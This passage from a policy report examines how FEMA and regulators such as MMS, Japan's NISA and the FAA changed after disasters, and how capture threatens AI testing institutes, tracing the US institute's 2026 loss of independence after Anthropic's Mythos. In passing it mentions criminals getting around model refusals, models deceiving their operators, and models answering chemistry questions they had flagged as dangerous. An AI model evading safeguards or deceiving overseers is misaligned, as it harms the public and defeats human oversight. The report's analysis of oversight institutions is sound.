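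Money was harder to get for things useful mainly in natural disasters. Officials turned down New Orleans's request to buy cheap, flat-bottomed boats for its police and firefighters to use in flood rescues. Alabama officials said federal rules made them build almost all of their roughly 50 yearly exercises around terrorism. GAO asked first-responder departments whether they agreed that the federal programmes focused on all hazards, and 31 of the 39 that answered disagreed. GAO had not chosen the departments to be representative, but they came from states with very different risks.

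### How much of Katrina this explains

The link is strongest for the shortage of trained staff. The official who led FEMA's work in Mississippi said he never had enough staff and had to borrow from the Forest Service and city fire departments. His colleague in Louisiana said the advance team could do perhaps half of what a day shift required. The House committee concluded that problems with staffing, training and organisation had made FEMA's poor performance in such a large disaster "all but inevitable". The Senate committee's *Overview* of its findings adds that FEMA's relationships with state and local officials had suffered partly because it no longer managed some of their grants.

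Others blamed FEMA's leaders. Brown had almost no experience of emergency management when he joined the agency, and the same was true of most of his front office. The Senate committee found no evidence that FEMA's place in the department was itself a problem. The head of GAO told the senators that leadership and resources probably mattered more, and pointed out that the Coast Guard belonged to the same department. It rescued more than 33,000 people after Katrina, so an agency could join a department preoccupied with terrorism and still respond well to a disaster. But the Coast Guard had planned and trained extensively for disasters, while FEMA's teams had no money for exercises.

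State and local governments made serious mistakes that had little to do with FEMA. New Orleans had promised to help people without cars leave the city but had no workable plan, although officials believed about 100,000 residents could not leave on their own. Louisiana's transport department had accepted responsibility for evacuation transport but prepared nothing. The levees had flaws in design and construction, and no government body had a plan for a breach. Birkland notes that the White House argued in its own review that the storm might have overwhelmed any authority, including the FEMA of the 1990s. In *Is Federalism the Reason for Policy Failure in Hurricane Katrina?*, Birkland and Waterman attribute some of the failures to the division of responsibility between levels of government, but they also point to the national focus on homeland security.

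Nobody can test the White House's argument properly, because Witt's FEMA never faced a storm like Katrina. Some of the weaknesses were also old, as twelve studies since 1992 had found problems with the reservists who make up most of FEMA's workforce in a disaster. The federal government still planned for hurricanes after 2001. In 2004 it sponsored an exercise about a storm very much like Katrina, but the resulting plans were still incomplete when Katrina struck.

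Most of those giving evidence also had their own actions to defend. Brown and the department's officials had reason to blame each other, and Congress had to defend its decision to put FEMA in the department. The most reliable evidence is therefore the facts they did not dispute, including the smaller teams, the vacancies and the transfer of grants. These explain much of the weakness of the federal response, but very little of the flooding or the failed evacuation. The shift in focus to terrorism probably made the disaster worse, though no one can say how many deaths it caused.

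### The Post-Katrina Act

The shock of Katrina pushed in the opposite direction. In April 2006 the Senate committee proposed replacing FEMA with a stronger body inside the same department, whose head could communicate directly with the President, as PBS's *Senators Propose Eliminating FEMA, Creating New Agency* (2006) reported. Congress instead kept FEMA and gave it back its preparedness work in the Post-Katrina Emergency Management Reform Act of 2006. The Act defines FEMA's primary mission as protecting the country "from all hazards", in a passage that the Center for Progressive Reform reproduces.

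The reversal was incomplete because FEMA stayed in the department, and rebuilding took longer than moving the functions back. GAO's *National Preparedness* (2009) reported progress but found that FEMA still had to complete its work on planning, exercises and assessment. In late 2025 it was still uncertain whether FEMA would remain in the department, according to Labowitz (2025).

### How to recognise the pattern elsewhere

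Nobody in Washington decided to neglect hurricanes, and two presidential directives of 2003 required an all-hazards approach, though one put special emphasis on terrorism. Most of the change was therefore not visible in the written mandate. Congress tied the new money to terrorism, and states planned the exercises and bought the equipment that it would pay for. Experienced planners and well-rehearsed teams take years to develop, and a larger national budget did not help FEMA keep the ones it already had. Total spending could therefore rise while work on hurricanes declined.

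The same pattern would be present in another body if four things were true:

- Total spending on the field holds steady or grows, so general cuts cannot explain the loss.
- Work on the older danger falls in absolute terms, measured in specialists, exercises, inspections or tests. A smaller share of a growing budget is not enough.
- The fall begins or clearly speeds up after the shock, and particular decisions connect the two.
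- The older danger is no smaller than before, and no other body has taken over the work.

FEMA is a good example of redirection, but its decline had started before September 2001, and its own budget may have shrunk while spending across the whole government grew. A study of FEMA's accounts alone might have mistaken the redirection for ordinary cost-cutting. A useful study of an AI institute would count the specialists and tests it devotes to biological weapons or loss of control before and after an incident, and check whether another office has taken up any work the institute dropped.

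## Capture: how overseers come to serve industry or officeholders

FEMA is not mainly a regulator, so no industry had much reason to control it. But companies may steer the bodies that oversee them away from the public interest, which economists and political scientists call capture. Accusations of capture often follow a disaster, and the reforms meant to end it can change an overseer's mandate considerably.

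### What counts as capture

The economist George Stigler argued in a 1971 article that industries usually obtain regulation for themselves and shape it for their own benefit. A few firms that each stand to gain a lot organise more easily than millions of people who each lose a little. Stigler's examples included state limits on the weight of trucks and licences for entering an occupation, both of which can keep competitors out. He never used the phrase "regulatory capture" in the article, as Carrigan and Coglianese point out in *George J. Stigler, “The Theory of Economic Regulation”*, but the article became the standard reference for the idea.

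Carpenter and Moss (2014), in *Preventing Regulatory Capture*, think scholars and journalists diagnose capture too easily. Almost any rule benefits somebody, so finding a company that gained from one proves little. They ask anyone who alleges capture to do three things:

- State what the public interest is, in a form that others could show to be wrong.
- Show that policy moved away from it and toward the interest of the industry.
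- Show that the industry intended this and acted effectively enough to have plausibly caused an appreciable part of the change.

In an 1892 letter, Richard Olney, a corporate lawyer, advised a railroad president not to seek the abolition of the new Interstate Commerce Commission, arguing that it satisfied the public's wish for supervision while supervising almost nothing. Scholars have often quoted the letter as proof that the railroads had captured the commission. Carpenter and Moss reply that it shows only what one interested observer expected. They require proof of intent, a demanding standard that they accept will miss some real cases, since companies seldom put such plans in writing.

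Carpenter and Moss treat capture as a matter of degree. Capture is weak if the public is still better off with the regulator than without it, and strong if it would be better to abolish or completely replace the regulator. Stigler worried mostly about rules that shut out competitors, but they think recent cases more often involve "corrosive" capture, in which companies get rules weakened or left unenforced.

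### How companies gain influence

A regulator that cannot measure a danger itself has to rely on what companies report. Its staff may also have worked in the industry or hope to work there. In 2011 a member of the Federal Communications Commission left to become a vice-president at Comcast, a company the commission regulated, after a series of decisions favourable to the industry. Carpenter and Moss argue that this makes capture plausible but does not prove it.

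Officials who work for years with the same companies may come to see problems as the companies do, without noticing the change. The legal scholar James Kwak calls this cultural capture. It is the hardest kind of capture to prove, because officials also change their minds for good reasons. Companies can also threaten a regulator with lawsuits or with complaints to the politicians who control its budget.

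Political capture works the same way, except that officeholders benefit. It is harder to define because elected politicians have a right to set priorities. A minister who openly moves an institute's staff from studying biological weapons to studying fraud may be making a mistake, but he has not captured the institute. The term fits better if he suppresses a finding because it embarrasses him, or orders a lenient test for a company that supports his party. Evidence of political capture must therefore show the minister's motive as well as the institute's actions.

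### The Minerals Management Service

On 20 April 2010, an explosion on the Deepwater Horizon drilling rig in the Gulf of Mexico killed 11 workers and started a leak of about 4.9 million barrels of oil. The Minerals Management Service (MMS), part of the US Interior Department, leased the seabed to oil companies, collected the government's royalties and regulated drilling safety. *Conflict of Interest That Led to the Gulf Oil Disaster* (Honigsberg, 2011) says that the MMS issued permits in violation of its own regulations, granted hundreds of exemptions and let companies draft rules that suited them.

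MMS already had a bad reputation. In 2008 the department's inspector general had reported that employees accepted gifts from oil companies and that two had sexual relationships with industry contacts. Carrigan notes in *Reform in Real Time* that these employees worked in a royalty programme of about 50 people, within a division separate from the one that regulated drilling. A second investigation, published a month after the explosion, found similar misconduct in a Louisiana office that inspected rigs. MMS looked like the clearest case of capture in recent history, but Carrigan (2014) observes in *Captured by Disaster?* that most people asked why the industry had captured the agency rather than how far the capture extended.

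Whether the Minerals Management Service (MMS) was captured depends partly on what the public interest was. If it is whatever voters and their representatives repeatedly choose, MMS had not moved far from it. In 1990 Americans told Gallup by almost four to one that protecting the environment should come before economic growth, but by early 2010 those who put growth first were ahead by 15 percentage points. Congress waived royalties in 1995 to encourage drilling in deep water. MMS officials testified at 22 hearings on regulation between 1982 and 1995, but at only one in the next 14 years. If the public interest is instead safe drilling at reasonable cost, MMS fell short, because companies moved into deeper water before they had the technology to drill there safely.

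There is some evidence that the industry intended to weaken oversight. The American Petroleum Institute, its main lobby, favoured rules that promoted "industry autonomy from government oversight", according to the presidential commission on the spill, as quoted by Rowell. It is less clear that the industry caused the change, since presidents of both parties also wanted more drilling. *Why Agencies Fail*, a political-science blog post, argues that MMS did exactly what members of Congress from the Gulf region expected. The companies might have influenced those members first, but that would be capture of Congress, which would need separate evidence.

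The commission also gave a simpler explanation. ENR's *Oil-Spill Panel Seeks Industry, Federal Actions* reported that its co-chairman Bob Graham said regulators lacked expertise and were "consistently outmatched". An agency can want to serve the public and still not understand what it is approving. Weak capture of MMS is plausible, but nobody has shown how much of the agency's failure it explains.

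Within a month of the explosion, Interior Secretary Ken Salazar announced that he would split MMS into three bodies, for leasing, safety and revenue. The Interior Department's *Salazar Divides MMS's Three Conflicting Missions* gives the conflict between these missions as the reason. The change was smaller than it looked, because revenue staff already worked separately and the new leasing and safety bureaus still shared an office in New Orleans and a computer system. A task force found 49 ways in which the two bureaus depended on each other and arranged for these dependencies to continue. Before the spill, Congress had been considering bills to merge more functions into MMS because MMS was bad at collecting royalties.

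New safety rules made more difference. The department set stricter standards for wells and for the devices that seal them in an emergency, and it required companies to have a system for managing risks. MMS had discussed such systems with the industry since the early 1990s and had started to write a rule in 2006, but the department made them compulsory only in response to the spill.

The two bureaus were separate for less than fifteen years. On 10 July 2026 Interior Secretary Doug Burgum signed an order merging them into a Marine Minerals Administration. According to the Interior Department's *Establishment of the Marine Minerals Administration*, reviews of the disaster had mainly blamed companies' operational failures, not the organisation of MMS. The order keeps revenue collection separate, leaves the safety rules in force, and says the merger will help the administration pursue "energy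 dominance". An association of offshore companies welcomed the plan, while an environmental group called it a handout to the oil industry (Newsday, 2026). Former investigators of the old system warned that the merger could harm oversight (Stevenson, 2026, *Interior seals offshore energy agency merger*).

The industry's approval shows that it expects to benefit from the merger, but not that it caused it. The department's argument is also incomplete, because companies can be mainly to blame for an explosion that a better regulator would have prevented. This was roughly Graham's view.

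### Japan's nuclear regulator

Before 2011 Japan's nuclear regulator, NISA, belonged to the economy ministry, which promoted nuclear power. Senior officials often took jobs with the utilities after leaving government. A former head of the ministry's energy agency joined TEPCO, the owner of Fukushima Daiichi, as an adviser two months before the accident there.

The Japanese parliament appointed ten people from outside government to investigate the Fukushima disaster. They held 900 hours of hearings and concluded that the relationship between NISA and TEPCO amounted to regulatory capture, as Nuclear Engineering International's *A manmade accident* reported. They wrote that the disaster was "manmade" and resulted from "collusion between the government, the regulators and TEPCO", as quoted in beSpacific's *Report*.

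The evidence on Fukushima comes closer to meeting Carpenter and Moss's test than the evidence on MMS does. The public interest in preventing a meltdown was clear. *The official report of The Fukushima Nuclear Accident Independent Investigation Commission*, published by the National Diet of Japan, describes how regulators decided years before the accident that utilities need not prepare for a long loss of all electrical power, then asked the utilities to write the justification. Such a loss led to the meltdowns at Fukushima. The commission also found that TEPCO feared new rules would interrupt operations at its plants and weaken its position in lawsuits, so it opposed them aggressively and drew out negotiations through the utilities' federation.

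TEPCO's long campaign against particular rules is better evidence of capture than a national habit of deference is. Capture implies intention, so the word would be wrong if deference alone had caused the accident. World Nuclear News' *Fukushima a disaster 'Made in Japan'* reported that the same inquiry singled out no organisation and blamed Japanese culture itself. The chairman's foreword to the English edition encouraged this reading.

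Japan abolished NISA in 2012 and created the Nuclear Regulation Authority, an independent commission attached to the environment ministry. The law generally bars its staff from returning to offices that promote nuclear power. Utilities had to meet new safety standards before restarting their reactors. An IAEA team that visited in 2016 praised the authority's independence but asked for better inspections and more expert staff. In November 2024 the authority rejected a restart for the first time, at Tsuruga 2, because an active fault might run beneath the reactor. A regulator controlled by the industry would probably not have done this.

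Pressure from the government has been harder to resist. After the energy crisis of 2022, the cabinet wanted to let reactors run for longer than 60 years by not counting time spent shut down. The authority's officials discussed the change privately with the economy ministry before its commissioners took it up in public. The commissioners approved it four to one in February 2023, and a law passed that May gave the ministry the power to decide how long reactors may operate. The authority still inspects ageing plants. The law is weak evidence of political capture because parliament voted for it, but the private meetings are more troubling.

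### The Federal Aviation Administration and the 737 MAX

Two nearly new Boeing 737 MAX airliners crashed in October 2018 and March 2019, killing 346 people. In both crashes, faulty readings from a single sensor led flight-control software called MCAS to push the nose down repeatedly. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) had certified the aircraft, but Boeing employees had done much of the checking on the agency's behalf, under a system that Congress had encouraged for years. Boeing had lobbied for a law, signed weeks before the first crash, that extended this delegation.

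A House committee reported in September 2020 that FAA managers had overruled their own engineers after Boeing objected to the engineers' safety demands. The committee also obtained a survey of Boeing employees who did checks for the FAA, in which 39 per cent of those who responded said they had felt undue pressure. These findings are fairly strong evidence of corrosive capture because they show a company acting to weaken oversight and sometimes succeeding.

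They explain the approval of MCAS less well. Boeing admitted in a settlement with prosecutors in January 2021 that two of its pilots had deceived the FAA about the software, which the FAA then left out of the pilots' manual. Deceived officials may still be loyal to the public. But the FAA's heavy reliance on Boeing made its officials easier to deceive, and a lack of money limited the alternatives. The FAA's acting head told senators in 2019 that doing all the work itself would take about 10,000 more employees and $1.8 billion.

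In December 2020 Congress let the FAA keep delegating work to manufacturers' employees but required the agency to approve those employees. Manufacturers also had to disclose more about critical systems. The reform focused on design, but the next failure was in production. In January 2024 a panel blew out of a 737 MAX in flight because workers had not put back the bolts that held it. That October the Transportation Department's inspector general concluded that the FAA was not overseeing Boeing's production effectively. Accident investigators later listed the FAA's weak enforcement as a contributing cause. In September 2025 the FAA let Boeing resume some of the final safety sign-offs that the agency had taken away after the crashes.

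### Does a crisis break capture?

None of the three disasters simply made an overseer serve the public again. Japan came closest, probably because it replaced the regulator, its legal basis and its reporting line, and then kept the reactors shut until they met new standards. In both American cases, most of the staff and working relationships stayed the same. American reformers also had little time before public attention faded. The *New York Times* and *Washington Post* published over 200 articles mentioning offshore oil or gas in May 2010, ten times as many as in March, but by August the number was approaching its usual level. By March 2011, more Americans put economic growth ahead of the environment than before the spill.

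Rules written during those months have lasted better than the reorganisation, because repealing a safety standard takes a formal procedure, while Burgum could merge two bureaus by signing an order. Carrigan sees some value in a largely symbolic reorganisation, because it can keep politicians from making permanent changes while public fear is temporarily high. This argument is weaker when the fear is justified and fades only because people stop paying attention.

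A crisis can also change who benefits from capture. Japan weakened the utilities' hold on their regulator, but the strongest recent pressure came from the cabinet. In the United States, the 2026 merger suits both the oil industry and a president who wants more drilling. A reform that protects a regulator only from companies may therefore leave it exposed to politicians with the same aims. Politicians can apply pressure by controlling the regulator's budget. The Oil Spill Commission recommended that oil companies pay for their regulators through regular fees, so that future Congresses would have less incentive to cut the funding. However, the fees might make the industry feel entitled to gentler treatment.

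### AI institutes and the companies they test

*Law Proofing the Future* (2026) names three conditions that make capture more likely: rapid innovation, companies that know much more than their regulators, and resources concentrated in a few firms. All three are present in AI. *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025) adds that capture need not involve corruption or come from developers. Lawyers, hospitals or media companies that feel threatened by AI might also press a central regulator to protect them.

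Most AI institutes don't regulate anyone, so capture would affect what they test, report and advise. Many of their experts have to come from a few companies. The American institute's head of AI safety, Paul Christiano, used to lead alignment work at OpenAI, according to Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need*. In April 2026, the government chose Collin Burns, a former Anthropic researcher, to run the institute, but the White House removed him four days later.

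| Possible route to capture | What the evidence supports | What is only plausible |
|---|---|---|
| Access by voluntary agreement | Developers can refuse or suspend access, as AISI found in September 2026 | Institutes soften tests or reports to keep their access |
| Recruitment from a few companies | Several leading staff used to work for developers | They favour former or future employers, or share the industry's blind spots |
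| Testing tools and computing | Closed models usually run on the developer's own computers during tests, although AISI has built testing software of its own | Developers use this to influence results |
| Costly rules | Large companies can meet fixed costs more easily than small ones | Developers use the institutes to shut out competitors |

The last claim has the weakest support, because institutes without regulatory powers cannot impose costly rules. They can still recommend tests that later become law. In 2023 Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, proposed to the US Senate that powerful models be licensed, which fits Stigler's theory. The next year OpenAI opposed a Californian bill that would have imposed safety duties on large developers, as a company seeking weaker rules would. Neither episode shows that a company steered an institute.

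Judging by the evidence against the FAA, the case for capture would be strong if an institute's managers dropped a test or rewrote a finding after a developer complained, and their own experts objected. Outsiders would find this hard to discover because the institutes publish only some of their results. Customers who cannot see an institute's findings mostly have to trust the developer. The Federation of American Scientists' *We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse* (2026) argues that AI safety claims still rely entirely on companies' own evaluations or on assessors the companies choose, though this overlooks the government institutes.

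Defenders of close contact reply that nobody can test an unreleased model without the developer's help. Araujo and colleagues warn institutes about capture but consider cooperation essential, especially during development, when a government or company can still add safeguards before release. Former employees of developers also know where a model is likely to fail. AISI's results give this defense some support. Transformer reports that OpenAI's and Anthropic's own documents on recent models list several vulnerabilities that AISI found, whereas a strongly captured institute would probably find few.

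But developers have good reason to welcome such findings, because they can fix a flaw before criminals use it. A finding that a model is too dangerous to release would hurt them far more, and would be a better test of an institute's independence. That independence matters most for catastrophic risk, where an institute may have to recommend delaying a release on uncertain evidence.

A legal right of access and more public money would make an institute less dependent on the developers it tests, but ministers would then control more of what it needs, which could make government pressure harder to resist. This danger may be growing in the United States, where the Federation of American Scientists expects recent Supreme Court decisions to expose federal agencies to more partisan influence.

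## The US institute after Mythos: testing moves toward the White House

Pressure from officeholders changed the American institute between April and November 2026. In those months, the federal government began to treat AI model testing as a matter of national security. The institute, which did the testing, lost two directors and much of its freedom to publish, and some of its staff began to answer to the White House. Mythos did not cause all of this. The institute's tasks had already changed in 2025, when there had been no incident.

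### The task list of 2025

Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick renamed the AI Safety Institute the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) in June 2025, less than five months after President Trump took office. He complained in his announcement, quoted in Nextgov/FCW's *Commerce rebrands its AI Safety Institute*, that "censorship and regulations have been used under the guise of national security". The change followed an election, and he cited no accident or attack to justify it.

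CAISI's new tasks included making voluntary agreements with developers, evaluating their models, and helping other agencies develop tests. It also had to represent the United States against "burdensome and unnecessary regulation of American technologies by foreign governments". This made it a public advocate for the industry whose products it tests. A minister openly ordered this, without any company having to capture the institute.

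The evaluations were to focus on "demonstrable risks", with cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical weapons as examples. This kept two of the most serious kinds of misuse but left out public safety and individual rights, which the institute had listed under President Biden. The list neither mentioned nor excluded loss of control, and the word "demonstrable" makes it unclear whether that risk would count. A tester can show today that a model helps a beginner with a dangerous synthesis, but it is much harder to show that a future system would resist its operators.

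The institute kept testing models, published an evaluation of the Chinese model DeepSeek and asked for public comment on how to deploy AI agents securely, according to Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety*. Many people had instead expected it to turn from safety to speeding up AI development.

### Mythos and the agreements of May 2026

In April 2026 Anthropic announced Mythos, a model it said excelled at finding security flaws in software. Anthropic at first limited access to certain companies, including Amazon and Microsoft, which used it for defensive work in a programme called Project Glasswing, the Miami Herald reported. The law firm Davis Wright Tremaine wrote that participants had reportedly found thousands of flaws in widely used software.

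The shock of Mythos came from a demonstration. It worried people who had paid little attention to AI safety, including Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, who feared for the banks. Mythos does not quite fit Birkland's definition of a focusing event, though, because Anthropic knew about the danger first.

The institute was poorly placed to benefit from this attention. The White House removed the institute's new head, Collin Burns, that same month after four days in the job, and Chris Fall replaced him. Transformer attributes the removal partly to the administration's hostility toward Anthropic, Burns's former employer.

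On 5 May the Commerce Department announced that Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI had agreed to let CAISI test their models before and after release. It had also renegotiated its 2024 agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic. According to Nextgov/FCW's *Commerce AI center will evaluate Google Deepmind, Microsoft and xAI models*, the tests could take place in classified settings, and CAISI would study versions of the models with their safeguards reduced or removed. Testing these versions matters because a model that refuses a dangerous request may still be able to answer it, and criminals often find ways around the refusal.

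By then, CAISI had completed more than 40 evaluations. A software industry association called it the "right institutional home" in government for this work. But later that month, the department removed the description of the three agreements from its website without explaining why.

### An order that put other agencies in charge

The administration was also working on an executive order about models like Mythos. Some officials had compared what they wanted to an "FDA for AI", after the agency that approves medicines, according to Tech Policy Press' *Trump Signs Previously Shelved AI Executive Order*. But even the May draft ruled out compulsory licensing. Trump refused to sign that draft because he thought it might hold back innovation, but less than two weeks later, on 2 June, he signed a very similar order.

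*Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026), an analysis by the lobbying firm BGR, identifies two notable differences between the signed order and an earlier version. The government would get up to 30 days with a model instead of 90, after some in the industry had pushed for 14. The signed order also added the Commerce Secretary to the officials the agencies in charge had to consult.

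The text, printed in the Federal Register's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), sets up a process with several steps:

- The Treasury, the National Security Agency (NSA) and the civilian cybersecurity agency, CISA, develop classified tests of how well models can carry out cyberattacks.
- They set a threshold above which a model counts as a "covered frontier model". The director of the NSA decides whether a particular model does.
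- The developer may give the government up to 30 days with a covered model before releasing it to other trusted partners.
- The government and the developer choose partners who get the model early, so that they can protect important systems such as power grids or banks.

Developers can decline to take part, but Levi, Ridgway and colleagues warn in *New AI Executive Order Calls for Frontier Model Security, Early Government Access* that those who do may find it harder to win government contracts. Levi and colleagues also see the order as a continuation of the voluntary testing that the Biden administration arranged in 2023, with the emphasis now on cybersecurity. This fits Kingdon's view that a government in a hurry uses a proposal that already exists.

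The order does not mention CAISI. The agencies in charge must consult the Commerce Secretary, through the director of NIST, when they design the process. But the order does not name either official among those the NSA's director consults about a particular model. Davis Wright Tremaine still expected CAISI to play a meaningful part, because so much of the government's technical expertise was there.

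The order also covers only hacking risk. A model that was poor at hacking would fall below the threshold even if it could help someone make a nerve agent or was unusually good at deceiving its operators. CAISI could still test such a model under its own agreements, but it would not count as a covered model. Because the threshold is classified, the government can also widen or narrow what it covers without telling the public.

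Mahoney and Thelen's theory predicts conversion for a voluntary institute founded by executive decision, but the June change was closer to layering. The administration left CAISI's tasks unchanged and built a second testing process alongside it, under agencies with more money, more political influence and long experience of secrecy.

### The halt on publication

On 9 June the *Wall Street Journal* reported, citing unnamed sources, that administration officials had told CAISI to pause its public reports on models while the order took effect. Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time* described a fight inside the White House over who should review the most powerful models and how much the public should be told.

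There are reasonable arguments for some secrecy. A detailed report on how well a model breaks into computers would show criminals which model to use and what to try. If the NSA's tests are classified, a public report on the same abilities could also reveal what those tests measure. These arguments apply much less to a summary that leaves out the methods, and hardly at all to a finding about weak safeguards that the developer has since fixed.

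Some of the criticism came from the President's own party. On 26 June, Ted Budd, a Republican senator, wrote to the National Cyber Director, Sean Cairncross, and the White House science adviser, Michael Kratsios, about the reported halt (Senator Budd's office, *CAISI Letter*, 2026). In the accompanying statement he appealed to industry's interests as much as to safety, arguing that more research from CAISI's experts would help American developers of models and benchmarks compete. In November, ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026) reported that the institute had "stopped publishing its research" and that in August Congress was still asking why the reports had stopped.

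That last statement is too broad. The institute's page, NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)*, lists assessments of GLM-5.2, which the Chinese company Z.ai released on 16 June, a week after reports of the halt, and of GLM-5.3, which came out on 14 August. Neither assessment can be an old report that stayed online.

Most likely, the halt applies mainly to American models, and officials exempted Chinese ones or allowed them case by case. Z.ai had released the weights of both models (the numbers that make a model work), so anyone could download and test them, and staying silent would have protected very little. The institute is also separately responsible for assessing "adversary" systems, and its results can help American companies. For example, its earlier report on DeepSeek found the model worse than its competitors in accuracy, security and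 cost. Officials might instead have quietly lifted the halt entirely over the summer, but this fits poorly with the November report that it was still in force.

If this explanation is right, the halt harmed the institute's standing more than a complete ban would have. An institute that publishes the weaknesses of foreign models but withholds those of domestic ones looks biased, even if everything it publishes is correct.

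### Export controls without the institute

On 12 June the administration put export controls on two of Anthropic's models, Mythos 5 and Fable 5 (the version of Mythos open to the public), in a letter signed by Lutnick. The Brennan Center (2026) describes the measure as a "chaotic" ban on foreigners using Fable 5. *Anthropic suspends top AI models after U.S. export control order* (DiMolfetta, 2026) reports that Anthropic responded by disabling both models for all its customers. They were available again on 1 July.

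This is a clear case of conversion. Governments normally use export controls to keep sensitive technology from foreign buyers, but these controls also stopped Americans from using an American product. Ten days earlier, Trump had signed an order disclaiming any compulsory licensing. Axios' *Inside the White House's AI power center* concluded that the controls effectively created a licensing regime that might extend to other developers.

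The same article shows that the formal division of responsibilities mattered little. Amazon took its worries about the safety of Anthropic's models to Bessent, whose department does not oversee AI testing. Bessent also persuaded Susie Wiles, the White House chief of staff, that Mythos might endanger the financial system, and she helped reopen contact with Anthropic. Cairncross thought the Treasury had become too involved, while Bessent and his allies thought Cairncross had not acted urgently enough.

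CAISI's role was technical. It seems to have tested the model days before the shutdown, and Fall was briefed on the model's capabilities and held meetings with Anthropic. But Transformer concludes that the evaluations had little influence on the outcome. Citing Politico, it names seven officials who took part in the discussions, none of whom worked for CAISI. The institute was just as marginal when the administration delayed and then approved OpenAI's GPT-5.6.

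A testing office doesn't have to decide whether a product may be sold. AISI's founding paper explicitly left such decisions to others, and elected governments have good reason to keep them. It is fairer to judge an institute's influence by whether the people who make those decisions rely on its findings. The evidence that they did not rely on CAISI's findings comes largely from journalists' unnamed sources, but some is public. In the documents where developers credit AISI with finding vulnerabilities in these models, they credit none to CAISI.

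### A secret framework and a second new name

In August the administration completed the voluntary framework required by the June order, but it had not published it as of 10 September, CBS News reported. The nonprofit Protect Democracy had already sued federal agencies for information about the framework (Hale, 2026, *Federal agencies sued amid allegations Trump admin could be using AI framework*). The two sides reached an agreement that month. But around the end of October, Cairncross's office declined to hand over the key documents, The Information reported in *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework*.

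Transformer reported in July that CAISI would play a "crucial" role in the voluntary standards, and later press reports agree that it has some role. But because of the secrecy around the framework, outsiders cannot check whether it lets CAISI give advice before a decision or only run tests that other agencies have chosen.

The second renaming had a different origin: an order Trump signed on 29 September to replace the term "artificial intelligence" across the government, according to The White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026). IANS's *Trump plans to rename AI 'superintelligence'* (2026) reported that he considered the word "artificial" inaccurate. In *Trump and CEOs try to shed AI's toxic branding*, Lawler (2026) sees the new label as part of an effort to improve the technology's public image. By 12 October the institute had become CAISSI. Some other agencies were still using "AI" in December,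 according to Giella's *Trump's superintelligence rebrand causes confusion among federal agencies* (2026).

Apart from replacing "AI" with "SI", the new name brought almost no change to the institute's tasks. All the main tasks reported in June 2025 are still on the list:

| Subject | June 2025 | Autumn 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Risks to test for | Cybersecurity, biosecurity, chemical weapons | "cybersecurity, biosecurity, and chemical weapons" |
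| Relations with developers | Voluntary agreements | "voluntary agreements" |
| Other agencies | Coordination on evaluation methods | Coordination "to develop evaluation methods" and carry out evaluations |
| Foreign rules | "burdensome and unnecessary regulation of American technologies" | The same words |

The 2026 list was therefore out of date. It gives the institute the lead in "unclassified evaluations", although the May agreements also allow classified ones. It describes the institute as "industry's primary point of contact" in the government for testing, although Amazon had gone to the Treasury. It does not mention the June order, and it includes Kratsios's White House office only as one of several bodies the institute should coordinate with. As with FEMA after 2001, the written mandate leaves out most of what had changed.

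The institute was still working on at least one danger other than hacking. In October the company Scale AI published DualChem, a test it had developed with the institute, with 600 questions on chemistry that could be used for good or harm. About 30 leading models answered about half of the questions correctly, and the best answered about two-thirds. Models often identified a question as possibly dangerous and answered it anyway, according to FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* (2026). The government had chosen chemistry as the subject. But the partnership dates from February 2025, so the test continues work that began before Mythos and doesn't show that Mythos led to more of it.

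### Reporting to the White House

In about April 2026, Lutnick invited Kratsios and Cairncross to help manage the institute, according to Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026), which relayed a report by The Information. In October the administration planned to move three of the institute's senior officials to the White House, where they would report to the two men. A White House official explained that coordination with the Commerce Department had been a problem, and that the institute's leaders needed to be closer to where the government made decisions about AI.

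In November two former officials told the Associated Press that the administration had recently asked the institute's officials to report informally to a White House office. By then the institute had no permanent director, because Fall had resigned after a few months. The head of NIST was doing the job in addition to his own.

The administration's argument has some force. In the export-control episode, half a dozen senior people handled a model and none of them was clearly in charge. An institute cannot do much good if its findings reach the White House late or only through a rival department. Some observers also thought that being closer to the President could bring the institute more prominence and perhaps more money.

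Critics fear that officials could change or play down the institute's findings to please the technology industry, or let politics influence decisions about cyberattacks and biological weapons. Caroline Siegel Singh of the Federation of American Scientists wants "nonpartisan or bipartisan technocratic experts" to make such policy. The White House did not respond to the Associated Press' specific questions about the institute.

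Burns's removal and the publication halt show that the White House can control the institute's leadership and what it says in public. But there is no public evidence that anyone in the White House has altered a finding, so the case for political capture is incomplete. The new arrangement is informal, which would make such interference hard to detect. When the British government moved AISI to the Cabinet Office, it announced the change and named the minister responsible. If the American institute drops a test or withholds a report, outsiders may not be able to tell whether NIST, Lutnick or the White House gave the order.

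### What happened to each part of the mandate

| Part | Change between April and November 2026 | Evidence that Mythos caused it |
|---|---|---|
| Legal basis | None; the institute still has no statute | Not applicable |
| Tasks | Same written list, but new agreements allow classified tests | Moderate |
| Range of risks | Same written list, but the new federal process covers only cyber capabilities | Strong |
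| Powers | None gained; the Commerce Secretary used export controls | Strong |
| Reporting line | Still formally in NIST, with informal reporting to the White House | Indirect |
| Freedom to publish | Halt on reports, except for some on Chinese models | Fairly strong |
| Budget and staff | Two directors left, and funding stayed very small | Weak |

Testing became much more important to the government, while the institute that specialised in it became less independent and had little say in the main decisions. The clearest evidence is its budget. Congress gave the institute $10 million for the year, and a loan from a federal technology fund brought the total to about $15 million, roughly a sixth of what the British institute had. The June order added no money. OpenAI asked policymakers to give the institute more money and support, and a House bill would have raised its funding to $20 million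 and put it into law.

The available evidence does not show that Mythos drew the institute itself away from catastrophic risk. Its work on chemistry continued, and nobody has published the counts of specialists and tests that would show a redirection like FEMA's. The shift is clearer in the government as a whole, where most of the new activity concerned software flaws and attacks on computer systems. Some cyberattacks could be catastrophic, but the June order also covers much more ordinary matters, such as hospital computers, security patches and the prosecution of hackers.

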